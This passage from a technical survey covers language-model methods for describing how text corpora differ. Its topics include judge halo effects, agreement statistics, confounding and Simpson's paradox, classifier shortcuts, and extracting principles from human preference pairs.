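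*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo in twelve language models that scored essays on several qualities. After an adjustment for real differences in ability, the scores for different qualities still had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. On the two sets of essays that allowed a direct comparison with people, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Replacing the verifier with people therefore doesn't remove the problem, which is why Zhong and colleagues warned their crowd workers about it.

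The halo effect seems to influence judgments of some qualities more than others. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports how often language-model judges agree on which of two answers has more of a given quality. They agreed on internal consistency 79% of the time when they preferred the same answer overall, but only 60% when they preferred different answers. They agreed on humour 92% of the time in both cases. Judgments of consistency therefore seem to follow overall preference, though pairs that split the judges may also be harder to tell apart. Interestingness sounds vague, but judges agreed on it 91% of the time when their overall preferences matched and 88% when they didn't, so one can't tell how consistently judges will apply a word just from how vague it sounds.

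### Testing for a shared meaning

A high score from one judge doesn't show that anyone else understands the phrase in the same way. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts, and a judge finds the first model's answer more engaging on 80 of them. A second judge also picks the first model 80 times. The two scores are identical, but the choices on individual prompts could look like this:

| | Second judge picks model 1 | Second judge picks model 2 |
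|---|---|---|
| First judge picks model 1 | 64 | 16 |
| First judge picks model 2 | 16 | 4 |

The judges agree on 68 prompts, exactly as expected if their choices were independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0. One judge might be going by clear writing and the other by questions to the user, with the first model ahead on both. If the four counts were 76, 4, 4 and 16, the scores would be the same, but the judges would agree on 92 prompts and kappa would be 0.75. A second judge is therefore useful only if we compare the judges' answers text by text.

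Kappa would also be high if both judges picked the better-written answer. A stronger test is to give people the description and unlabelled pairs of answers, and ask which answer fits it better. If the judges pick the first model's answer 80% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, most of what the judges detected is not what readers understand by the phrase. One could also ask a separate group which answer is better overall. If both groups choose the same answers, the user learns no more from "more engaging" than from "better".

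The crowd workers' check of the 2023 system gives some idea of how much vagueness matters. Their V for "uses vivid imagery" was 80% lower than the verifier's, the largest proportional drop among the 13 published descriptions. For "discusses coronavirus", which leaves little room for interpretation, it was only 22% lower. But V for "contains business keywords" fell almost as much in proportion as V for "uses vivid imagery", so vagueness isn't the only cause.

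### Making descriptions more precise

VibeCheck tries to prevent vague descriptions by having the proposer define both ends of every axis. For humour, the low end is a serious tone and the high end is frequent humour. Dunlap and colleagues did not test the same axes without definitions, so we don't know how much the definitions help. Even with them, agreement between the two judges varied widely, with a kappa of 0.90 on whether a maths solution has explicitly labelled steps, 0.62 on humour, 0.33 on the use of mathematical notation and 0.32 on personal pronouns. Pronouns are easy to define, but "rarely" and "frequently" are not, and a program could count pronouns more reliably than either judge.

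Judging each description separately may reduce halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main procedure, citing earlier research on halo effects in people and related effects in language models. Separate judging takes more calls to the judge than judging several descriptions together.

The choice of name also matters for descriptions that come from SAE features. Movva and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews by generating ten names for each of 20 features. Together, the descriptions explained 76% of the variation in star ratings with the best-fitting names and 61% with the worst-fitting names. For one feature, the best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which alone explained 10% of the variation. The worst name, about the restaurant trying to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3%.

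A description can also be too narrow. If the model reads only the texts where a feature is strongest, it may write "is about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues adjusted how they chose texts for each dataset, and they note that the right level of detail depends on what the user needs.

### Removing repeats

Descriptions can repeat even when a model is told to make them distinct. VibeCheck prompts a model for "mutually exclusive" axes and later merges similar ones, yet its top ten axes for comparing people with GPT-3.5 included three versions of one finding.

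Many systems therefore cluster similar descriptions or use a model to decide which ones to merge, but the result can depend heavily on how one defines a repeat. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of how AI companions describe themselves, tried three versions of the question on the 15 most similar pairs of entries. The judge merged all 15 pairs when asked whether two entries had the same underlying theme, one when told to answer no if the subject matter differed, and six when told to ignore the subject matter and compare the disposition that the entries revealed.

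Two human coders applied the third version to 100 pairs and had a kappa of 0.02, so they agreed about as often as expected by chance. On the 58 pairs where they agreed, they confirmed 95% of the judge's decisions to keep entries apart but only 41% of its decisions to merge them. Personal reflections are probably harder to compare than complaints about airline staff. Still, a system that merges automatically could delete real findings, so it would be safer to group similar descriptions and let the user see them all.

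A method that chooses predicates jointly doesn't need to define which descriptions count as repeats. In a regression on all the descriptions together, a description that is true of the same reviews as another adds nothing to the prediction, even if the two are worded differently. The LASSO step in HypotheSAEs will therefore usually keep only one of two near-identical features.

But this doesn't remove every repeat. Movva and colleagues found 15 significant descriptions of popular headlines, including "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" and "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome". Both could be significant because they differ slightly in meaning, or because the verifier made different mistakes on each, so that two imperfect measurements of surprise predict clicks better than one.

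Joint testing can also hide a real finding. If the answers for two descriptions have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each description's weight is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the answers were uncorrelated. Both descriptions may then look insignificant, even though either would be clearly significant without the other.

### Whether people find the results useful

Human ratings suggest that people usually understand these descriptions but don't always find them useful. In the study by Movva and colleagues, at least two of the three raters found 29 of the 30 significant descriptions interpretable and 24 helpful. But people can all find a description clear and still apply it to different texts, and these ratings don't measure that.

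Xu and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs' standard selection with a version that accounts for other variables, such as how much time a teacher spends managing behaviour. Each method wrote ten descriptions of how maths lessons in which teachers dealt well with students' mistakes differ from those in which they dealt with them badly, and ten of how speeches by Republicans and Democrats differ. The researchers set aside the descriptions that both methods had found, and two experts on each subject rated how helpful the rest were, from 1 to 5. The five found only by the standard selection averaged 2.50, and the five found only by the other version averaged 3.10.

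The experts had to choose from lesson descriptions of uneven relevance. One from the standard method was about directing students in practical tasks such as collecting items, which gives little information about how a teacher handles mistakes. One from the other method was about having students explain concepts to each other in small groups. The gap between the averages is weak evidence because there were only ten descriptions and four experts. Even the better average is close to the middle of the scale.

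## Confounded and spurious descriptions

Even a clear description that holds on thousands of held-out texts doesn't explain why two corpora differ. Suppose a system reports that refund requests are more common in reviews of the low-price airline than in reviews of its parent. The verifier may have counted ordinary complaints as refund requests, in which case there may be no difference. The difference may also be real but come from a *confounder*, a third factor that differs between the corpora, such as the share of reviews about delays. In a dataset for training a classifier, a difference can be a *shortcut*, a superficial pattern that reveals the label, which may be what the user wants to find.

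### Differences that don't exist

A proposer asked for differences will usually return some, whether or not there are any. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) tested a similar tendency by asking models to identify the rule behind a series. The models sometimes described rules that contradicted the series, and OpenAI's o3 did so even when it recognised the rule as wrong.

Testing on held-out texts removes most descriptions that arise by chance, especially with a limit on false discoveries, which Pope and colleagues set at 5%. But it doesn't correct the verifier's mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that about 31% of conclusions about group differences were wrong when they used labels from the best models they tested.

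A user can also check whether the corpora differ at all before asking for a description. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, propose this test:

1. Give a language model some texts labelled with their corpus, and have it guess the corpus of each held-out text.
2. Count the correct guesses.
3. Shuffle the true labels of the held-out texts many times, and count how many guesses match after each shuffle.

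The p-value is then

p = (1 + shuffles with at least as many matches) / (1 + all shuffles)

For example, a model that guessed "subsidiary" whenever a review mentioned lack of legroom might correctly label 116 of 200 reviews, 100 from each airline. If 11 of 999 random shuffles of the labels produce at least 116 matches, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012. The test is valid for any model that hasn't had access to the held-out labels, and the user runs it once instead of once per description. A high p-value doesn't prove that the corpora are the same, since a better classifier or more texts might still reveal a difference.

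A description can have a low p-value and still be false, because the verifier may mislabel texts. In an example from Modarressi and colleagues, a model labels any text that mentions a vehicle as "talks about cars", including texts about boats. If one group mentions boats more often, the labels will differ between the groups even on held-out texts, but the description will be false. The researchers therefore have a person score the held-out texts without knowing which group each came from.

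### Differences with another cause

Zhong and colleagues (2023) discuss confounding in their comparison of happy moments, where women's accounts mentioned children or family more often than men's (V = 0.08). This doesn't show that family plays a larger part in women's relationships, because women might mention people of all kinds more often. Suppose 60% of women's accounts and 44% of men's mentioned another person, and half of those accounts in each group mentioned family. Family would then appear in 30% of women's accounts and 22% of men's, which gives the same V of 0.08 although neither group favoured family over other people. More of the women might also have had children. The crowd workers could also have added to the difference if they associated women's activities with family and read family into ambiguous accounts.

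Preferences raise the same problem, since people may seem to like engaging answers when they actually like accurate ones. Researchers can address this by holding the suspected confounder constant. Dunlap and colleagues did so by using only maths problems that both models had answered correctly. The correctness of the final answers then can't explain the judges' preference, though mistakes in the working still could.

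A confounder can even reverse a difference, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose each airline has 1,000 reviews, all of them about either delays or comfort, and the following numbers ask for a refund:

| Topic | Subsidiary | Parent | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | 400 of 800 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | −0.10 |
| Comfort | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | −0.05 |
| All reviews | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.21 |

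The subsidiary's passengers ask for refunds twice as often overall, but less often within each topic. The overall figure is higher because four-fifths of the subsidiary's reviews are about delays, which lead to many refund requests on both airlines. If each airline's reviews were split equally between the two topics, the share asking for refunds would be 27.5% for the subsidiary and 35% for the other airline, and V would be −0.075.

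Which figure to use depends on the question. A manager deciding how many refund staff to hire needs the overall figures. A manager who wants to know whether the subsidiary's passengers are more inclined to ask for refunds needs to compare within topics. But if the subsidiary's scheduling causes more delays, those delays are part of why its passengers want refunds, and adjusting for topic would hide a real effect of the scheduling.

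Random assignment is the surest protection against confounders. Modarressi and colleagues point out that a difference between two groups of texts can be interpreted causally if the texts come from a randomised trial, but not otherwise. Giving two language models the same prompts offers some of the same protection.

### Searching within groups

Without random assignment, a researcher can still look for differences that hold within groups of similar texts. Xu and colleagues added this option to HypotheSAEs, which uses a LASSO regression to select SAE features. The researcher chooses a *covariate*, a known property such as topic or date that divides the texts into groups. The SAE has already measured every feature in every text, so the program can adjust the measurements for the covariate before it selects features for the language model to name.

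One version of the method, called *demeaning*, subtracts each group's average. In the refund example, among reviews about delays, 80% come from the subsidiary and 52% ask for a refund. A subsidiary review in this group that asks for a refund therefore gets 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 for its airline and 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 for its request. A parent airline review that asks for a refund gets 0 − 0.80 = −0.80 and 0.48. After the same adjustment to reviews about comfort, refund requests are associated with the parent airline, as they are within each topic, whereas the unadjusted numbers linked them to the subsidiary.

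Large groups can still dominate after demeaning, so the method also weights each text by the inverse of its group's size. With 1,900 reviews about delays and 100 about comfort, each review about comfort would count 19 times as much as one about delays.

Demeaning doesn't help when a difference has opposite directions in different groups, because the two can cancel. Humour, for instance, went with winning votes on writing prompts and losing them on technical prompts in the Chatbot Arena data. For such cases, Xu and colleagues add an *interaction term*, the product of a feature z and the covariate c:

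score = βz + δc + γ(z × c)

The feature's weight is β when c is 0 and β + γ when c is 1. If humour has a weight of −1 on technical prompts (c = 0) and 1 on writing prompts (c = 1), then β is −1 and γ is 2. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, a model without the interaction term would give humour a weight close to zero. The program ranks features by the larger of |β| and |γ|, so a feature that matters in only one group can still rank highly.

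Interaction terms need a lot of data. With 1,000 features and three covariates, there are 3,000 of them, and most are nearly always zero. If a feature is active in 5% of texts and an unrelated covariate is true of 10%, their product is nonzero in only about 12 of 2,400 texts.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of congressional bills. The rare-group test was the hardest version of their recovery test for social policy, where such bills made up only a fifth of corpus A. In the reversal test, the researchers put bills on five subjects in A and bills on five others in B, then swapped the sides for bills from after 2011. These are the scores for surface similarity:

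| Method | Rare group | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the right texts | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Demeaning and reweighting | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Demeaning only | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Interaction terms | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Plain LASSO | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Direct prompting | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Direct prompting with covariate labels | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Given arbitrary groups | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Each version did well on the problem it was designed for but no better than plain LASSO on the other. Users therefore have to judge in advance whether a reversal is likely. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reversals are rare. Labelling the texts with their covariates in a prompt didn't help, so the improvement came from the statistical adjustment.

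The social-policy bills in the rare-group test were rare only in corpus A, because B contained the other four-fifths of them. "Is about health" would therefore have been a good predictor of B, although the planted difference was narrower, such as mental health versus the drug industry. Demeaning removes this broad predictor by comparing health bills only with each other. The test is therefore better evidence that the method handles confounding by topic than that it finds differences among very few texts. The covariates also identified the three relevant topics, though not the differences within them.

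The adjustment made less difference on real texts. Plain LASSO and LASSO with demeaning and reweighting agreed on seven of ten descriptions of maths lessons and eight of ten descriptions of speeches in Congress. The experts found the descriptions unique to the adjusted version somewhat more helpful. They also rated how much they learned from seeing each difference broken down by the covariate. On this measure, the adjusted version's unique descriptions scored higher for lessons (3.50 against 2.33) but lower for speeches (1.50 against 2.50), though each average for speeches covers only two descriptions.

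The covariate for speeches separated policy debate from procedure, such as scheduling votes. Three of the eight shared descriptions were still about procedure, which Republicans discussed more. They probably did so because they controlled Congress in 2005–07, when all these speeches were given, and so managed its schedule. No adjustment could separate party from majority status in this collection, because every Republican belonged to the majority.

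The method's main limit is that the researcher must name the covariate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't discover confounders, correct for ones the researcher leaves out, or turn a description into a causal claim. Covariates must also divide the texts into categories, and very narrow categories may contain too few texts for a reliable comparison.

### Shortcuts in datasets

A classifier that learns a shortcut can do well on its own dataset and fail elsewhere, so people who build or use datasets have good reason to look for shortcuts. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues looked for them by treating the texts with each label as a corpus.

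The researchers first tested their system on MNLI, a dataset for training models to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second. They gave the system only the second sentences, which shouldn't reveal the answer by themselves. It described those from contradicting pairs as "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, and that some models predict a contradiction whenever "not" or "never" appears, regardless of the first sentence.

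For a dataset of spam text messages, the system described spam as having "a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers then gave ten of their own messages about research, all containing links, to a classifier that was 99% accurate on this dataset. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links. The sample was small, but the messages were otherwise unchanged.

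The third example is SUBJ, a dataset meant to test whether a classifier can detect subjectivity. Its subjective examples are 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, and its objective examples are 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of a film review.

Each of these patterns is acceptable for some purposes. A link may be reasonable evidence of spam in a text message from a stranger, but not in an email between colleagues. Zhong and colleagues let the user decide whether a correlation is a bug, and whether sounding like a review is close enough to being subjective.

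### Testing whether a classifier uses a shortcut

A classifier may ignore a pattern even if it is common in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present a system that finds such patterns and then tests whether a classifier relies on them:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so no verifier has to interpret a phrase.
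2. A second model checks the programs, the first model rewrites faulty ones, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests find patterns that are associated with a label, then repeat the check on held-out texts.
4. The system looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it will wrongly predict the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern.
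5. GPT-4o makes small edits that remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits.
6. The system measures how much the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

On MNLI, this process reduced 625 suggestions to ten patterns. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model trained here as a classifier, relied on nine of them and that the related model RoBERTa relied on six. The table gives five examples. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

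| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability, points | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentences share more than two words | implied | 3.49 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| the second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| the second sentence contains a negation | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
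| the sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the second sentence | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | no | no |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the only one that failed for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is reasonable, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by nearly as much as removing a negation did. The pattern appeared in only about 1% of contradictions, or about 17 of the 5,000 sampled sentence pairs, so there may have been too few edits to confirm an effect. RoBERTa's results on three other patterns are more convincing, because the drops were below three points and the confidence intervals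 included zero in all three training runs.

Some of the edits contain errors. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. If the other six changed it and the classifier correctly changed its answer each time, those edits alone could lower the average probability by up to six points, which is close to the smallest drops confirmed for BERT, about seven points. However, label changes should affect both classifiers, and RoBERTa's drops were much smaller, which suggests that label changes contributed less than six points.

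There is also some evidence that finding these shortcuts is useful. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns and tested it on HANS, a dataset in which shared words are a misleading clue. BERT's accuracy rose from about 52%, barely better than guessing, to 65%.

UNMASK also found ten patterns in each of two datasets of positive and negative film reviews, all of them sentiment words such as "stupid" or "superb". Only 13 of the 20 were common enough to test, and the edits showed no reliance by the classifier on any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures, not a shortcut. But the edits had to keep each review's sentiment. If GPT-4o replaces "stupid" with another criticism, a good classifier will still call the review negative. The result shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular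 words, but it may still depend on sentiment vocabulary in general.

### What an edit can't show

An edit that removes a pattern always changes something else too. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and note that UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured drop in probability can overstate the effect of any single pattern. In a dataset of toxic comments, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 points, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect.

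UNMASK can also test only patterns that a short program can detect, which excludes most differences in topic or style. In one category of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the category had no superficial patterns or had some that their programs couldn't detect.

More fundamentally, editing a finished text can show how a classifier responds to it, but not why someone wrote it that way. Suppose a classifier guesses the sex of the person who wrote about a happy moment, and becomes less likely to guess "woman" when "my daughter" is changed to "my friend". The classifier relies on mentions of family, but it would respond the same way whether women value family more, mention people more often, or are more often parents in this collection. Comparing mothers with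 fathers would help separate these explanations.

In MNLI, likewise, BERT's reliance on negation doesn't explain why the contradictions contain so much of it. A likely reason is that crowd workers wrote them, and adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some workers instructions that discourage negation, then comparing the two groups' sentences and the classifiers trained on them.

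## Extracting principles from preference pairs

Developers train models on preference data, which records people's choices between answers to the same prompt but usually not their reasons. If the chosen answers form corpus A and the rejected ones corpus B, each text in A has a counterpart in B that answers the same prompt. Often the same models wrote the answers in both corpora, so the corpora differ only because of people's choices. A principle such as "select the response that is more concise" combines a comparative predicate, "is more concise", with the claim that people tend to choose the answer it fits.

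### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and work back to a list:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the choice marked, and suggests principles that could explain it. It does this with two prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
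2. A program clusters the suggestions by meaning.
3. The program keeps one random principle from each cluster.
4. A language model reads every pair and votes on each principle, for the first answer, the second answer or "not applicable".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the choices, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

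The proposer performs the first three steps and the verifier performs the last two. The final test is new. A language model receives the whole list of principles and a set of pairs, and must pick the answer people chose in each pair. The share it gets right is the *reconstruction accuracy*. VibeCheck also predicted preferences from several descriptions together, but it used a regression with fitted weights, whereas here the language model determines how to combine the principles.

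Suppose a principle applies to 20% of 1,000 pairs and agrees with people's choice in 70% of those. It is right on 140 pairs and wrong on 60, for a net score of 80. Guessing on the other 800 pairs would get about 400 right, so using the principle alone would reconstruct about 540 choices, or 54%. Five such principles would reach 70% if each covered a different fifth of the pairs, but only about 54% if they all made the same predictions on the same 200. Principles that each score well individually can therefore make a poor list if they overlap.

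The table shows some of the results. The invented tastes dataset has 30 pairs that follow three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. AlpacaEval is a collection of answers that people compared, and its reversed version swaps the chosen and rejected answers.

| Choices to reconstruct | Model without a list | With the extracted list | With a list nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
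| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | – |
| AlpacaEval reversed, GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | 40.8% |

Checking mattered a great deal, as it did in the 2022 system. On the ordinary AlpacaEval choices, though, the list made GPT-4o slightly worse, because the model's preferences already mostly matched people's. Reversing the choices removes that advantage, but a model that always picked the opposite of its own favourite would have scored 72.3%, more than the 66.4% achieved with the list. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model reverse its preferences even on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, the 66.4% partly measures how well the model inferred that it should reverse its preferences.

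The voting step is also useful without reconstruction. To look for unwanted preferences, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on over 13,000 pairs. These are some results for Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, often about controversial subjects. Coverage is the share of pairs to which a principle applies. An accuracy below 50% means people tended to choose the answer that doesn't fit the principle.

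| Select the response that ... | Arena, coverage | Arena, accuracy | PRISM, coverage | PRISM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| is more concise and structured | 95.5% | 42.9% | 94.6% | 42.7% |
| provides a numbered list format | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |

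### Rewriting principles that fail

A proposer given a single pair often produces a principle that fits only that pair. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found one such principle that favoured engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked for more general principles and kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In a second version, they also generated principles from three similar pairs at a time.

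On choices that followed five planted principles, these changes raised reconstruction accuracy from 92% to 93% or 94%. On real choices between more and less harmful answers, the better version scored 60.75% and the original method scored 60.65%. A list of irrelevant principles, like the one about cats and dogs, scored 56.6% on the same pairs. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so even the advantage over irrelevant principles is small relative to that error.

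*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) goes further by rewriting weak principles. Its method, ICAI+, tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops it early if it applies to very few of them or its accuracy is below about 55%. If the accuracy is between about 55% and 65%, ICAI+ shows a language model some pairs that the principle gets wrong and some that it gets right. The model then writes a more precise version, meant to correct the errors without creating new ones on the other pairs, and ICAI+ tests that version too. HypoGeniC also uses mistakes, but to write new descriptions rather than repair old ones. The repaired principles in ICAI+ often contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details unless the user asked for brevity.

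The researchers then chose 30 principles that together best predicted the training choices by majority vote. They compared several ways of turning the same 30 principles into decisions. These are averages over three datasets and six language models, with margins of error of about two to three points:

| Who or what decides | Original, training pairs | Original, new pairs | ICAI+, training pairs | ICAI+, new pairs |
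|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reads the list | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

On new pairs, ICAI+ improved majority voting by about four points but the language model by only one, a gain that could be due to chance. Clifford and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that a language model can fill the gaps in a poor list with its own preferences, while a majority vote depends only on the principles. In a separate test, rewritten principles did better than ones that had only passed the filter, which suggests that the rewriting itself helped.

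With the original principles, majority voting was almost nine points less accurate on new pairs than on training pairs. The main cause is probably that some principles were chosen because they fit the training pairs by chance. With DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, for example, the median chosen principle applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%), and at least half of the principles were right on every training pair they applied to. The principles' average accuracy was 88% on the training pairs and 59% on new ones.

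The paper names three problems that ICAI+ at best reduces. One is that coverage and accuracy don't show how good a list of principles will be. ICAI+ clearly raised coverage but hardly changed how well a language model could reconstruct choices from the list. Lists with different contents can also score about the same. For the PRISM choices, DeepSeek's list included principles about personal relationships and detailed meal descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini's included principles about cash flow and cleaning steps. Reconstruction from the two lists was correct for 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices.

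A list of principles also doesn't determine which answer to prefer when the principles conflict. Given the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote picked the same answer for only 73.4% of pairs. ICAI+ raised this agreement to 78.4%.

Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that an original principle applied, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single model asked twice gave the same vote 80.5% of the time. Rewriting the principles hardly helped, as agreement between models was 73.0% for ICAI+ principles.

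These results make it hard to attribute a model's accuracy to the list it reads. This study asked the model which response was "better overall" based on the principles, so the model could still rely heavily on its own preferences. The main comparison also did not include a model without a list. A list about cleaning steps and cash flow applies to few conversations, so much of the 66% accuracy probably came from GPT-4o-mini's general preferences about answers.

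### Sparse autoencoders on pairs of answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapt HypotheSAEs to preference data. For each pair, they subtract the second answer's embedding from the first's and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Feature values can be negative here. A positive value means the first answer has more of some quality, and a negative value means the second does.

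As in HypotheSAEs, a language model names each feature and a second model tests the name, here on 300 held-out pairs. The researchers keep a feature only if the second model's labels correlate significantly with its values. They then fit a logistic regression for each remaining feature:

chance that people chose the first answer = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the preference for the feature after accounting for length.

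The SAE and the feature names don't depend on the choices, so they can show what a dataset could measure before anyone pays to label it. If both answers to every prompt are equally polite, no number of choices will reveal whether people value politeness. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the answers, the features mostly concern tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model was instructed to write four answers to each prompt that expressed different values, the features are more about content.

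The researchers compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model, a neural network trained to predict people's choices. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement in AUC over guessing. The figure was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices about helpful and harmless answers.

Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. A judge found that at least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The judge ignored direction, so a feature about avoiding a topic counted as a match for someone who enjoyed reading about it. The features therefore often concern the right subject but may not capture the annotator's reason.

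Movva and colleagues also compared the top ten descriptions from their method with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their 50 descriptions, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they tested all the descriptions together, 34 and 21 were significant, so each method found things that the other didn't. Inverse Constitutional AI produced broader principles and missed two large effects on Chatbot Arena, a preference for headings and lists and a dislike of refusals. The comparison predates ICAI+.

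On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In the strongest cases, the user had usually asked for something harmful and one of the two models had complied. The researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the pairs that the feature picked out changed what a model learned.

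### Loose wording, length and rare differences

Descriptions extracted from preference pairs can still be vague. Almost every pair has a longer answer, but it is hard to believe that 97% contain one that is "overly lengthy". The verifier had to vote on every rule even if unsure, so it probably treated "overly lengthy" as "longer". SAE features have a similar problem. Three researchers rated 47 of the most predictive descriptions, and a majority found each one interpretable. But across seven datasets, the average correlation between a feature and the labels based on its name was only 0.33.

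Length is the most obvious confounder, since longer answers tend to have more lists, examples and detail. Inverse Constitutional AI tests each principle without adjusting for length, so part of the preference for numbered lists could be a preference for longer answers. The regression in *What's In My Human Feedback?* adjusts for word count, and formatting such as headings and lists still raised the win rate on Chatbot Arena by 19 points.

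Other confounders remain. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators may have disliked these answers because they were irrelevant. One user, for instance, asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. The features can't easily represent irrelevance because they come from the answers without the prompts.

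Even a single choice can have several plausible explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both models asked what this meant. The annotator preferred the longer reply, writing that the shorter one sounded snarky, particularly in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A proposer that saw only the choice might well conclude that people like detail. Bell and colleagues therefore generate principles from such written reasons, which few preference datasets include.

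Both methods can easily miss rare differences. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, even if it is right on all of them. Bell and colleagues point out that this kind of data also underrepresents safety principles, because ordinary conversations seldom call for them and current models already follow many of them. An SAE is limited by its number of features. On Community Alignment, an SAE with the usual 32 features had 24 distinct ones with reliable names, while one with 128 features had 72. Subtle differences are also hard to find. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) used an SAE of the usual size to compare groups of preference pairs, and found clear differences between the groups in PRISM but few in Community Alignment, probably because one model had written all the answers.
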